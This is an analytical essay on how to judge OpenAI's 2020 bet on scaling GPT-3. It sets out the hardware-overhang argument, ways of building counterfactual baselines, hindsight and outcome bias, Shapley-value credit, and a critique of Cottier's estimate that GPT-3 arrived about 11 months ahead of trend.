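# Counterfactual Baselines for Judging the Bet on Early AI Scaling

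## What the early-scaling bet was and what it promised

The early-scaling bet is the choice to train language models with far more computing power than the trend of the time implied. OpenAI, the American company that later released the chatbot ChatGPT, made this choice in 2020, and other companies followed. Some people at OpenAI and elsewhere came to defend it on safety grounds. They argued that powerful AI would arrive sooner but more gradually, giving people more time to find and fix problems. Judging the bet requires a view of how AI develops and of what Google, other companies, governments and chipmakers would have done if OpenAI had held back.

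### Language models, training compute and scaling laws

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, which are words or fragments of words, given the text so far. During training, the model processes a great deal of text, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. The average error in these predictions is called the loss.

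Nearly all large language models use the transformer, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. In a transformer, a mechanism called attention lets the model's representation of one token draw on its representations of other tokens, in proportions that the model learns. During training, the model can process all the tokens in a passage in parallel, which suits chips that do many multiplications at once. Engineers can also enlarge a transformer by adding and widening layers, with little need for new ideas. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that GPT-2 and GPT-3, the two OpenAI models that matter most here, both use a variant called the transformer decoder. In a decoder, each token draws only on the tokens before it.

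Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes two of these, one multiplication and one addition, and working out the corrections afterwards takes about four.

In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported that the loss of a transformer falls in a predictable way as the number of parameters, the amount of data or the training compute grows. The usual form of such a scaling law is

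L(C) = L∞ + a·C^(−α)

where C is compute (or parameters, or data), L∞ is a floor that the loss never goes below, a is a constant and α says how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks. The exponent is small. If α were 0.05, ten times the compute would remove about 11 per cent of the loss above the floor, and a hundred times the compute about 21 per cent. Progress of this kind is expensive but steady, and a laboratory can train a few small models, draw the line through them and read off what a much larger one should achieve. Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that a growing compute budget should go mainly into larger models, with much smaller increases in data and training time.

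Relying on the scaling laws was a gamble for two reasons. First, researchers had observed them only over a certain range, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of deep learning theory, still treats them as local empirical models, not universal theorems. Second, the laws describe loss, and nobody could tell from a loss curve which tasks a larger model would be able to do.

### What OpenAI did in 2020

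*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, May 2020) presented GPT-3. The model had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times GPT-2's 1.5 billion and ten times as many as any earlier model that used all its parameters for every token. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so the rule of six gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Its design was the same as GPT-2's except for the attention pattern in some layers.

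Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million parameters up to the full-size GPT-3, to see whether the scaling law would hold. It held with only slight deviation over two more orders of magnitude of compute than Kaplan and colleagues had covered. More surprisingly, the largest model was much better than the smaller ones at picking up a task from a few examples in its input, with no further training. On LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage, GPT-3 reached 86.4 per cent accuracy when given such examples; the previous record was 68 per cent. It still did poorly on some tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

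This outcome was far from obvious beforehand. Other researchers had compared two recent record-holders on LAMBADA, seen that doubling model size added only 1.5 points, and concluded that adding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was the wrong approach. Even the independent writer Gwern Branwen, an enthusiast, admitted in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3, to having thought that the curves were starting to bend and that models beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. The essay's title refers to the idea that intelligence comes from simple learning algorithms once they have enough computing power and varied enough data. "Bet" is a fair word because OpenAI was acting on something close to this idea before most of the field accepted it.

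The bet required little money by a large company's standards. In the July 2020 forum post *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Andy Jones put the computing cost of GPT-3 at about $5 million and guessed that labour cost another $10 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending roughly $20 billion a year on research and development and about the same on capital investment. Jones thought that large companies could already afford a billion-dollar successor and that their executives only had to see the point of it. Spending headroom is the gap between what developers spend on training and what they would spend if they recognised its value.

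### Timelines, takeoff and hardware overhang

The safety argument for the bet uses three more terms. *Timelines* are how long it takes until AI can do most of the work people do. *Takeoff* is the period between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond it, and it is called slow or fast depending on how long it lasts. The two can vary separately, at least in principle. Human-level AI could come soon and then improve over many years, or come late and far surpass human level within months.

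*Hardware overhang* is computing power that exists but that nobody yet uses for AI, so that capability can jump once someone does. Suppose that researchers find a way to build human-level AI at a time when running it takes most of the world's suitable chips. They can run very few copies, and anyone who wants more has to wait for factories. Now suppose that they find the same method ten years later, when chips have become so plentiful and cheap that it needs a thousandth of the world's stock. Its owners could run a thousand copies within days, or train a far larger successor straight away. (People use "overhang" in several other senses, some of which have more to do with budgets than with chips.)

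### The argument for scaling early

The case for the bet comes down to four premises:

1. Training larger models now uses up computing power that would otherwise lie idle.
2. With less computing power lying idle, takeoff is slower.
3. A slower takeoff gives people more time to solve safety problems.
4. That extra time is worth more than the time lost because powerful AI arrives earlier.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (Hadshar and Lintz, 2023) gives the fullest sympathetic statement of the case. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for AI that matches people in every area.) Neither Hadshar nor Lintz worked at OpenAI or fully believed the argument, but they wanted to set it out well enough that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would recognise it. They granted that long timelines followed by a slow takeoff would be better still,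 but argued that a slow takeoff is more likely if AI comes soon, so anyone who waits for the ideal combination may get AI that arrives late and suddenly.

By Jones's estimate, the chips for GPT-3 came to about 1 per cent of what Nvidia, the main supplier, sold to data centres in a single quarter. A run of that size barely reduces any overhang of idle computing power. For the bet to work as its defenders describe, other people had to respond to GPT-3 by spending as well, and Jones did expect it to set off projects a hundred times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies. But that spending is largely the same competition that critics hold against OpenAI, so it is hard to credit OpenAI with reducing the overhang without also giving it some blame for the competition.

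The link between idle hardware and takeoff speed is also open to doubt. One reader objected to Hadshar and Lintz that companies cannot choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. If a new algorithm can make AI a thousand times more capable on the same chips, it matters less that all the chips are busy. Hadshar and Lintz agreed that nobody can pick a takeoff speed directly, but they pointed to other ways an overhang could build up if development waited: a sudden advance in chips, a sudden increase in investment, or a ban on large training runs that later ends.

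They also preferred early AI because they thought agreement to slow down at a critical moment would be easier among the few laboratories at the frontier in 2023 than among the larger group that might lead ten years later. Those few laboratories were all Western, and most of their leaders took the dangers seriously enough to support safety research. This argument assumes that the present leaders are unusually cautious and that hurrying does not make them less so. Hadshar and Lintz listed the first assumption among the points that could decide the whole case.

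Part of the case for early scaling was that a month during takeoff would be worth more than a month before it. Safety researchers could experiment on very powerful systems instead of guessing about them, and could use each generation of models to help make the next one safe. Governments would be more likely to act, because they tend to regulate what they can already see. Ordinary people would have time to get used to the systems and learn how to guard against misuse.

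If the bet brings takeoff forward by *d* months and lengthens it by *g* months, and a month during takeoff is worth *w* months before it, the bet is worthwhile when *w* × *g* is greater than *d*. One reader of Hadshar and Lintz, discussing a pause in development, guessed that six months now trade for about three months later. Another put the value of time during takeoff, for safety research, at ten times that of time beforehand. Together these figures favour the bet comfortably, since *w* × *g* is 30 and *d* is 6. They are guesses, though, and *g* is the least reliable of the three because it depends on how large the overhang would have grown without the bet.

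Even if all four premises are true, the path they support could be the safest one available and still be terrible. Hadshar and Lintz treated the claim that we could get through a short, slow takeoff safely as a separate one, and said they understood it least. Critics reject that claim outright. If Anyone Builds It, for example, argues in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* that racing ahead would be "suicidal" with the safety problem so far from a solution.

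### When the argument appeared

*Planning for AGI and beyond*, which Altman signed and OpenAI published on 24 February 2023, is the company's best-known statement of the argument. Altman used a two-by-two table to combine short or long timelines with slow or fast takeoff, and wrote that "many of us" at OpenAI considered the "safest quadrant" to be "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". The reasons were easier coordination, "less of a compute overhang", and more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt. Altman also expected that AI able to speed up its own development could cause major changes very quickly, and that even a transition with a slow start would "happen pretty quickly in the final stages", so most of the extra time would come near the beginning of takeoff.

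This was almost three years after GPT-3. In 2020, Brown and colleagues gave a scientific reason for building the model, which was to test whether learning from examples would improve with scale. Their discussion of its wider effects covered misuse, bias and energy. A reader who first sees the safety argument in 2023 may well suspect that OpenAI came up with it after the fact.

The argument is older than that. Jones's post of July 2020 opens with another forum user's remark, from a discussion of the GPT models, about reducing "the chance of a hardware overhang". Jones's own conclusion was more worrying. GPT-3 had shown everyone that an overhang already existed, and companies might now rush to exploit it. Other forum commenters that year argued that spending as much as possible on compute straight away would leave fewer surprises for later, and were asked in reply what would happen if the spending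 led directly to AGI. Inside OpenAI, the worry about overhang seems to go back to the company's early years, though the evidence is recollection written down long afterwards.

In August 2022 Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI employee, described some of the leadership's thinking in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, a post that Altman reviewed in draft. Hilton wrote that OpenAI's leaders thought a slow takeoff more likely than most people who worked on AI safety did, and had more hope of solving safety problems by experimenting on capable models. But only a stronger belief, that training larger models would cause a slow takeoff, supports the bet. In March 2026 Hilton warned that much of the post no longer held and that OpenAI's leaders had a strong tendency to make misleading statements. Their published reasons are therefore poor evidence of why they scaled. Those reasons could still be good,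 and a bet made for profit could still have made the world safer.

By late 2026, scaling had gone far beyond GPT-3. OpenAI announced a new model, Astra, in September, and the introduction to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* raised the question of whether having a billion users was a disadvantage. AI was also helping with AI research. Fortune (2026) reported that month that agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, now did much of the troubleshooting for OpenAI's researchers, and that the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. People still set the research priorities and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy. In most cases where agents succeeded at a job lasting four to eight hours, a person had helped at least once. If the bet did provide extra time during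 takeoff, that time should start to be useful at about this point.

The four premises are about how actual history differs from one in which OpenAI did not train GPT-3 when it did. That alternative history is the *baseline*, and without it we can't tell from the speed of AI progress since 2020 whether the bet was a good one. In the baseline, Google might have trained a similar model a few months later, or nobody might have done so for years while unused chips accumulated. The same bet could look pointless, reckless or wise depending on the baseline, so anyone who praises or blames OpenAI for scaling early has to specify one first.

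## What it means to compare the bet with a world that did not happen

"If OpenAI had not scaled" is too vague to serve as a baseline. An analyst has to specify what to remove from history and when, what to hold fixed, and what to let change in response. The reason OpenAI did not scale also matters, because it affects what others would have done. If OpenAI had run out of money, its researchers could have taken the same plan to Google. If its leaders had decided that large models were dangerous and said so, others might have hesitated. If the scaling curves had flattened, nobody would have had much reason to build a model like GPT-3.

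Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, uses breakfast to show that the outcome of a counterfactual can depend on how one changes the cause. Suppose there had been no oatmeal in the kitchen. If that was because nobody had gone shopping, there would have been no bread either, but if the children had finished the oatmeal, there would have been bread to eat instead. Virmajoki proposes changing the cause in a way that has no separate effect on the result, as if someone had lifted the oatmeal out of the cupboard. For OpenAI, the equivalent is its leaders deciding in early 2020 not to train a larger model, for reasons they keep to themselves.

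A baseline also needs an end date. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, retells two historians' argument that the Spanish Armada of 1588 came close to landing an army in England. Had it landed, Spain would almost certainly have conquered the country, but Spain's next king was far less capable, and the English would probably have driven the Spanish out fairly soon. The two histories differ enormously in 1590 but perhaps not very much a century later. Similarly, OpenAI could have advanced the field by a year or two in 2020 and made little difference to where it stands in 2030.

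### Five baselines

| Baseline | What happens instead | What stays as it was | What it helps to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unpublished GPT-3 | OpenAI trains GPT-3 but does not publish it: in May 2020 it keeps the model and the results secret | The scaling laws of January 2020 are public; other companies have the same money, chips and staff | Whether telling the world about GPT-3 was wise |
| 2. OpenAI does not scale | From early 2020 OpenAI trains nothing much larger than GPT-2, and others proceed at their own pace | Other companies' plans, budgets and beliefs in early 2020 | Whether OpenAI's own choice to scale was wise |
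| 3. No ChatGPT | Large models exist, but in November 2022 OpenAI releases no chatbot | Everything before that date, including GPT-3 and its rivals | What a popular product did to investment, competition and public attention |
| 4. Late rush | Nobody scales for several years, then everybody rushes | The methods and chips of early 2020, and the forces that improve them apart from large-scale AI | Whether early scaling made takeoff more gradual |
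| 5. Agreed restraint | Laboratories or governments agree to hold back by limiting training compute | Technical knowledge, and the temptation to cheat | What cooperation could have achieved |

The baseline in which OpenAI trains GPT-3 but does not publish it isolates the effect of publishing the results. It cannot show whether training the model was a mistake, because the model exists in both histories. If rivals would not have changed their plans without the paper, OpenAI could have had a large model for safety research while setting off much less of a race.

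The scaling laws came largely from OpenAI, which complicates the baseline where OpenAI does not scale. A company with no interest in large models might never have published them. A better baseline makes a smaller change, keeping the January paper and removing only the decision to act on it. This baseline also does not specify what everyone else does, and if nobody else scales for years, it can turn into the late rush.

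Defenders of the bet need to compare it with the late rush, or a similar scenario, because they claim that AI would otherwise have come later and more suddenly. Under agreed restraint, there would also be years without very large models, followed by a rush if the agreement collapsed. OpenAI could not have brought about such an agreement alone, so agreed restraint is a harsh standard for judging its decision to train one model, but a fair one for asking what the company might have done with its influence.

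### Rules for altering history

The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account of what makes a "what if" statement true. "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true, roughly, when C happens in the possible worlds with A that are most like ours. The difficulty is deciding which worlds those are. Suppose President Nixon had a button wired to the nuclear missiles. It seems obvious that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world where he presses it, the wire fails and no war follows looks far more like ours than a world destroyed by nuclear war.

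Lewis answered by ranking the kinds of similarity. Avoiding large, widespread violations of the laws of nature matters most, followed by matching actual history perfectly for as long as possible, and then by avoiding even small violations. Rough resemblance afterwards counts for little or nothing. The right alternative world is therefore identical to ours until just before Nixon presses the button, when one tiny "miracle" makes it diverge. After that it follows the ordinary laws, so the missiles launch.

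People make a similar mistake about GPT-3 if they assume that another company would have built a model like it in 2020 just because that keeps the alternative history close to what happened. The alternative has to start in early 2020 and follow from the plans and budgets people had then.

History has no exact laws to run forward, so historians and political scientists need further rules. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), which Virmajoki goes through one by one:

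1. State the supposed cause and effect clearly.
2. Connect them by principles that are consistent with one another and with the supposed cause.
3. Change as few well-established facts as possible.
4. Stay consistent with well-established theory.
5. Stay consistent with well-established statistical patterns.
6. Look for consequences of the connecting principles that someone could test in the real world.

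The economic historian Robert Fogel broke the second rule. He argued that without railways the American economy of the nineteenth century would have grown only slightly more slowly, because inventors would have had a strong incentive to develop the internal combustion engine sooner. As Lebow recounts, the philosopher Jon Elster replied that a society able to build cars that early would almost certainly have built railways too. Someone could make the same error with the late rush by supposing that no company saw the value of large models for years, but that companies still bought AI chips at the pace they really did. In reality, they bought many of those chips to train and run large models.

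Virmajoki and Lebow disagree about how far to follow the side effects of a change. Virmajoki favours a surgical change, which alters one fact, even impossibly, and applies the usual theories to what follows. A colony of 1,000 bacteria that doubles every hour cannot contain 8,000 after two hours, but if it had, it would clearly have contained 16,000 an hour later. Lebow considers surgical changes unrealistic in history. If Richard Nixon had won the election of 1960, one might expect him to have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. But a president that hawkish might well have sent American forces to rescue the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, and with Fidel Castro gone there would have been no communist Cuba to put missiles in. The surgical approach seems good enough for a narrow question, such as what other laboratories learned from the GPT-3 paper, but Lebow's objection is hard to dismiss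 when the question concerns the whole industry several years later.

A long chain of suppositions is unlikely to hold even when each step is reasonable. Lebow imagines Mozart living to sixty-five and founding a style that holds back romanticism and then nationalism, so that neither world war happens. If each of five steps has even odds, the probability of the whole chain is about 3 per cent. The late rush needs at least four steps: nobody scales for years, chips keep getting cheaper at much the same rate, something persuades everyone at once, and capability then jumps too fast for people to adapt. If each step has a 70 per cent chance given the ones before it, the probability of all four is 24 per cent.

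Lebow points out that such figures do not prove that actual history was inevitable, since any alternative is improbable when described in enough detail. It is better to treat each baseline as a family of histories. The late rush, for instance, covers every history in which several years of small models end in a surge of spending.

Tetlock and Belkin also worried that each school of thought would invent the alternative history that suits it. Defenders of OpenAI will tend to think of the late rush, while its critics will think of agreed restraint. Virmajoki doesn't see this variety as a problem and recommends mapping the histories that different theories allow. That is a good reason to keep five baselines, provided that nobody chooses among them after seeing which verdict each one leads to.

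### Judging the decision by what people knew in 2020

Comparing actual history with a baseline gives an estimate of what the bet did. Whether it was a good decision depends on what people at OpenAI could have known in 2020, and they did not know what everyone else would do. If *p* is the probability that others would have scaled soon anyway, the expected value of the bet is

*p* × (its value if others would have scaled soon) + (1 − *p*) × (its value if they would not)

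Evidence that turns up later can show what others were really planning. It cannot change the *p* that was reasonable at the time.

Keeping the two apart is difficult. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints the classic 1975 experiments on hindsight bias. Students in Israel read a description of about 150 words of an unfamiliar event, such as the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal, and gave probabilities for four possible outcomes. One group read nothing about the result, while each of four other groups read that a different outcome had happened. Students not told the result gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8 per cent, and those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In all 24, students who read that an outcome had happened rated it more likely than students not told the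 result did, by 10.8 percentage points on average, although most of the reports were false.

Asking people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. When Fischhoff told 80 other students the result and asked them to answer as if they did not know it, the gap was still 9.2 points. In a third experiment, with 94 students, those who knew the outcome guessed what uninformed students had answered, and their guesses were off by 8.7 points in the same direction.

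Knowing the result also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who had read of a British victory rated its relevance 5.78 on a seven-point scale, and students who had read no outcome rated it 4.28. The scaling laws of January 2020 may be a similar case. They look decisive now, and the small gain on LAMBADA that led other researchers to call more hardware the wrong approach looks minor. A fair judge has to give both findings the weight they had before GPT-3.

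Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists a successful replication in 2021, with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. It also lists failures in 2024 and 2025. The exact figures from 1975 are therefore less reliable than the general warning about hindsight.

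Asking the question in reverse may reduce the bias. Tetlock and Lebow asked foreign-policy experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis became inevitable, and when every more violent ending became impossible. The two questions logically have the same answer, but the experts saw substantially more room for chance when answering the second. Anyone who thinks large language models were inevitable by 2020 could ask when it became impossible for the field to go another five years without them.

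People tend to judge a decision by its outcome even when they know the right probabilities. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to rate the thinking behind 15 medical decisions, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8 per cent of patients. Students rated the decision 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, ratings were 0.70 points higher after a success. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether the outcome should count. Seven said no, but it had still affected their ratings.

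This result has held up better. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart cases with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The effect was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, larger than in the original. Even among people who said outcomes should not count, the effect was 0.64 standard deviations.

Neither a catastrophe in 2027 nor a safe transition would by itself show whether OpenAI decided well in 2020. But Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision when the judge cannot see what the decision-maker knew. That applies to some extent here, because outsiders know only part of what OpenAI's leaders knew.

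Baron and Hershey also found that people judge a choice by what would have happened otherwise. In one experiment, 40 students rated a man's choice of a certain $200 over an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated it 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. A baseline is likewise a claim about the option not taken. Suppose a newly found document showed that Google had been a month from training its own GPT-3. We could then attribute much less effect to OpenAI, but the document would bear on the quality of OpenAI's decision only if people there could have known or guessed how close Google was.

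### Replaceability and the "but for" test

Replaceability is the degree to which others would have done the same thing if one actor had not. It is a problem for the simplest test of responsibility, which lawyers call the "but for" test. Under this test, an act causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without the act. Lewis developed a similar philosophical theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes general agreement that the simple version needs refinement.

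Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus around the same time. If either had not invented it, the other still would have, so under the "but for" test neither contributed anything. Sempere applies the same reasoning to GPT-2. Suppose ten people copy the model and release it, and the first release does all 10 million units of damage. Each person can truthfully say that the other nine would have released it anyway, so under the test nobody is responsible for any of the damage.

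Cases like these are called overdetermined. Two fires, each able to burn down a house, may reach it together, or one may destroy it before the other arrives. If Google was already on its way to a model like GPT-3, OpenAI resembles the fire that arrived first. Wikisum's notes on Wright's *Causation in tort law* describe a legal test from 1985 that counts something as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the result. OpenAI would pass this test however close Google was, but the test does not measure how much each cause contributed.

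### Dividing the credit between two laboratories

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, gives each participant a share equal to the average amount they add on joining, taken over every order in which the participants could have joined. Sempere recommends it because the shares always add up to the total, and participants who make equal contributions get equal shares.

In an invented example, two laboratories, A and B, could each try to build the first GPT-3-like model, meaning one of roughly GPT-3's capability or better. If neither tries, the model arrives in mid-2023. If only A tries, it arrives in mid-2020, 36 months sooner. If only B tries, it arrives in mid-2021, 24 months sooner. If both try, A builds it first, so it still arrives 36 months sooner.

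On the "but for" test, A is responsible for 12 months, because without A the world would have waited one more year for B. B is responsible for nothing. That leaves 24 of the 36 months unexplained. The Shapley calculation is as follows:

| Order of joining | Months A adds | Months B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 36 | 0 |
| B, then A | 12 | 24 |
| Average | 24 | 12 |

The shares now add up to 36 months. If the two laboratories had been equally fast, each would have scored 0 on the "but for" test and 18 on this one. The months count as credit or blame depending on whether it was good for large models to come early.

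Shapley values can lead to bad decisions when other people have already made up their minds. In one of Sempere's examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can fund a joint project worth 15 units, which needs both of them, or separate projects worth 10 units each. If both are still free to choose, Shapley values work well. Each would be credited with 7.5 units for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so they choose separate projects and produce 20 units in total. But if Bob has already paid into the joint project, Alice's money would add 15 units there and only 10 elsewhere. Her Shapley value for the joint project is still 7.5, so following it would lead her to choose the separate project. Defenders of the method reply that someone whose choice is settled should be treated as part of the circumstances, not as a participant. To apply this to 2020, we have to decide whether Google's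 plans were settled or would depend on what OpenAI did.

The method can also reward work that adds nothing. Suppose a donor can either save one life alone or join a project that saves three lives and that another donor would fully fund anyway. A simple Shapley calculation gives the donor credit for 1 life in the first case and 1.5 in the second, even though joining the project saves no additional lives. Laboratory B likewise gets 12 months, although the model would have arrived on the same day without it. The method may be reasonable for dividing blame afterwards, but it is a poor way to decide what to do.

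The shares also depend on who counts as one participant. Google and DeepMind had the same parent company in 2020 but ran separate research groups. If B is counted as two laboratories, each able to build the model in mid-2021, A's share falls from 24 months to 20, even though the events are the same. If B stays whole but the list adds a chip supplier that neither A nor B could do without, A's share falls to 10 months. There is no obvious place to stop dividing participants, and Sempere found the same sensitivity in a vaccination example after splitting a government into ten agencies.

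Finally, Shapley values require more guesses about worlds that did not happen than the "but for" test does. To find A's share, the "but for" test requires one unobserved date, when B's model would have appeared without A. The Shapley value also requires the date A's model would have appeared without B and the date a model would have appeared with neither, which is the hardest to estimate. Moving this last date from mid-2023 to mid-2026 raises A's Shapley share from 24 months to 42, while the "but for" share stays at 12.

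## How far ahead of trend GPT-3 arrived

To say what OpenAI's choice changed, we need to estimate when someone else would have built a similar model. The most detailed estimate comes from Ben Cottier's study of how large language models spread, written in 2022 for the research organisation Rethink Priorities and posted in January 2023. He concluded that GPT-3 came about 11 months ahead of trend, and that its release sped up work on larger language models at Google and DeepMind by about six months. The first estimate is much less certain than his interval suggests, and the second is largely a judgement based on the first.

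### The case studies and the definition

Cottier studied how the ability to build such models spreads between developers. He found 13 GPT-3-like models from before September 2022 and examined nine models in detail, including two whose developers had apparently aimed at GPT-3's level and fallen short. He tried to establish each model's training compute, cost and team size, and how much its developers had published. He got direct information from people behind only three of the nine, and filled the gaps with papers, interviews with other experts and his own estimates. According to a note in his database, the data are incomplete and the sources are not always the most reliable available.

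A model counts as GPT-3-like if it is dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token, and was trained to predict the next token. Its training must also have used at least 10²³ FLOP, roughly a third of GPT-3's training compute, and enough data to approximately follow the known scaling laws. There is no upper limit on compute.

Training compute is used here as a proxy for ability because developers test their models on different tasks and in different languages, whereas anyone can calculate training compute from parameter and token counts. Cottier calls it a flawed proxy, since a developer can waste any amount of compute. He does not count Meena, a chatbot that Google announced in January 2020, as GPT-3-like, even though its training took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which is over the threshold.

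### Three estimates of when GPT-3 was due

Cottier asked when experts, just before May 2020, would have expected a model with GPT-3's training compute. He made three estimates and averaged them.

One estimate extends past growth. Cottier used an interactive chart of the data behind *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), a study of 121 notable models, and cut it off just before GPT-3. He then held a straight edge against the trendlines to see when each would reach GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Different choices of models and starting dates gave very different answers:

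| Models in the trendline | Growth per year, in factors of ten | Months after GPT-3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models since 2010 | 0.8 | 17 | 40% |
| Language models since late 2015 | 1.1 | 9 | 20% |
| All models since 2010 | not given | 33 | 20% |
| All models since late 2015 | 0.4 | 75 | 10% |
| Unusually large models only | 0.3 | 22 | 10% |

The weighted average is 25 months, which puts the expected date in June 2022.

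These lines mostly describe a typical notable model, but GPT-3 was the largest of its day, so Cottier made another estimate that allows for outliers. Models with about ten times the trendline's compute were common. Meena was one, and a translation model from 2014 used about 18 times the trendline's compute. He therefore estimated when the trendline for language models since 2010 would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute, and got late July 2020, only two months after GPT-3.

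The remaining estimate comes from one unnamed researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety laboratory. The researcher thought GPT-3 had "probably pushed other labs in this direction about a year earlier" than they would otherwise have gone. Cottier converted this to an expected date of May 2021.

He gave the average trend a weight of 30 per cent, the trend with outliers 50 per cent and the remark 20 per cent:

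0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months

That makes the expected date April 2021, with a 90 per cent interval of 5 to 17 months after GPT-3. He gave the outlier estimate the most weight because, although it was less rigorous, it came closest to what he wanted to measure.

Cottier thought GPT-3 arrived early because OpenAI was willing to pay for the compute and able to solve the engineering problems. He estimated that the final training run cost about $12 million and that the total, including trial runs and preliminary experiments, was about $49 million (90 per cent interval $15 million to $130 million). That is well above Andy Jones's estimate of $5 million, but far less than Google spent on research each year. Cottier thought OpenAI was probably ahead of Google because it was more willing to pay. If so, the date of a replacement depends on when somebody else would have become willing,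 and the trend in past models is weak evidence about that.

### How firm the 11 months are

The three estimates differ too much to justify the interval around their average. Two of them, 25 months and 2 months, lie outside the range of 5 to 17 months that is supposed to contain the answer with 90 per cent probability.

The range is so narrow because of how Cottier calculated it. He took the standard deviation of the trendline results, which is 10 months without the 75-month result, and used it as the margin either side of each estimate. But a margin of one standard deviation covers only about 68 per cent of a normal distribution, and covering 90 per cent takes about 1.6. He then combined the estimates as if their errors were independent, which shrinks the margin to 6 months. They are not independent, as he acknowledged, because the average trend and the trend with outliers use the same data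 and partly the same line. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the interval would run from 1 to 21 months ahead of trend. If the margin were also widened to 1.6 standard deviations, it would run from about 5 months behind trend to 27 months ahead.

The 75-month result also raises the average. Cottier left it out when measuring the spread but kept it in the average, where it accounts for 7.5 of the 25 months despite a weight of only 10 per cent. The result implies that nobody would use as much compute as GPT-3 until the second half of 2026, but Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, used about 1,600 times as much. Without this result, the average-trend estimate falls to 19 months and the overall figure to 9.

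The outlier estimate is just as sensitive. At 0.8 factors of ten per year, allowing for a tenfold outlier makes the expected date 15 months earlier, which cuts GPT-3's lead from 17 months to 2. On the steeper line for language models since late 2015, the same allowance would make GPT-3 two months late. The data don't establish that the allowance should be tenfold rather than fivefold or twentyfold.

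GPT-3 can even look far behind when measured against a different trend. In May 2018, OpenAI's analysis "AI and Compute" showed the compute used in the largest training runs growing very quickly. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) extended that trend by almost three years and found that staying on it would have taken about 100 times GPT-3's compute. By its count, compute for the largest runs had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018 and less than once since.

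Much of that apparent slowdown came from AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing program. Analysts then thought it had used nearly as much compute as GPT-3 later did, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power in AI, now lists it at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a five-hundredth of GPT-3's total. The old, higher figures for AlphaGo systems probably distorted some of Cottier's trendlines too. A very high point near the start of a period makes later growth look slow, and the trendlines with the slowest growth in his chart were those for large models and for all models since late 2015.

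### GPT-3 in the current data

The largest training runs before GPT-3 in Epoch AI's table are Meena and AlphaStar, DeepMind's October 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II. Each took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3 came seven months after AlphaStar and took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, 2.8 times as much as either.

Whether that is a large jump depends on how fast records were already growing. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI's *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models* (2024) estimated growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times a year for models among the ten largest at release. If compute had grown from AlphaStar's level at the faster rate, a run of GPT-3's size would have been due in mid-May 2020; at the slower rate, it would have been due in late September. GPT-3 appeared on 28 May, between two weeks late and four months early. A weakness of this calculation is that it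 starts from a single record, which may itself have been ahead of trend. Still, the result is much closer to Cottier's 2 months than to his 25.

Among language models alone, GPT-3 stands out more. It used about nine times the compute of the largest one from 2019, Google's T5, and about 160 times that of GPT-2, which was 15 months older. But compute for language models was growing unusually fast. Epoch AI estimates that it grew by a factor of 9.5 a year from mid-2017 to May 2024, and attributes this to a low starting point. The largest language models caught up with the largest AI systems of any kind around mid-2020, and growth then slowed to a factor of about 5 a year, though the date of the slowdown is uncertain by more than a year either way. GPT-3's compute was therefore a big step up for a language model but fairly ordinary for a record-setting AI system, so OpenAI's choice to use it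 for predicting text was more unusual than the amount.

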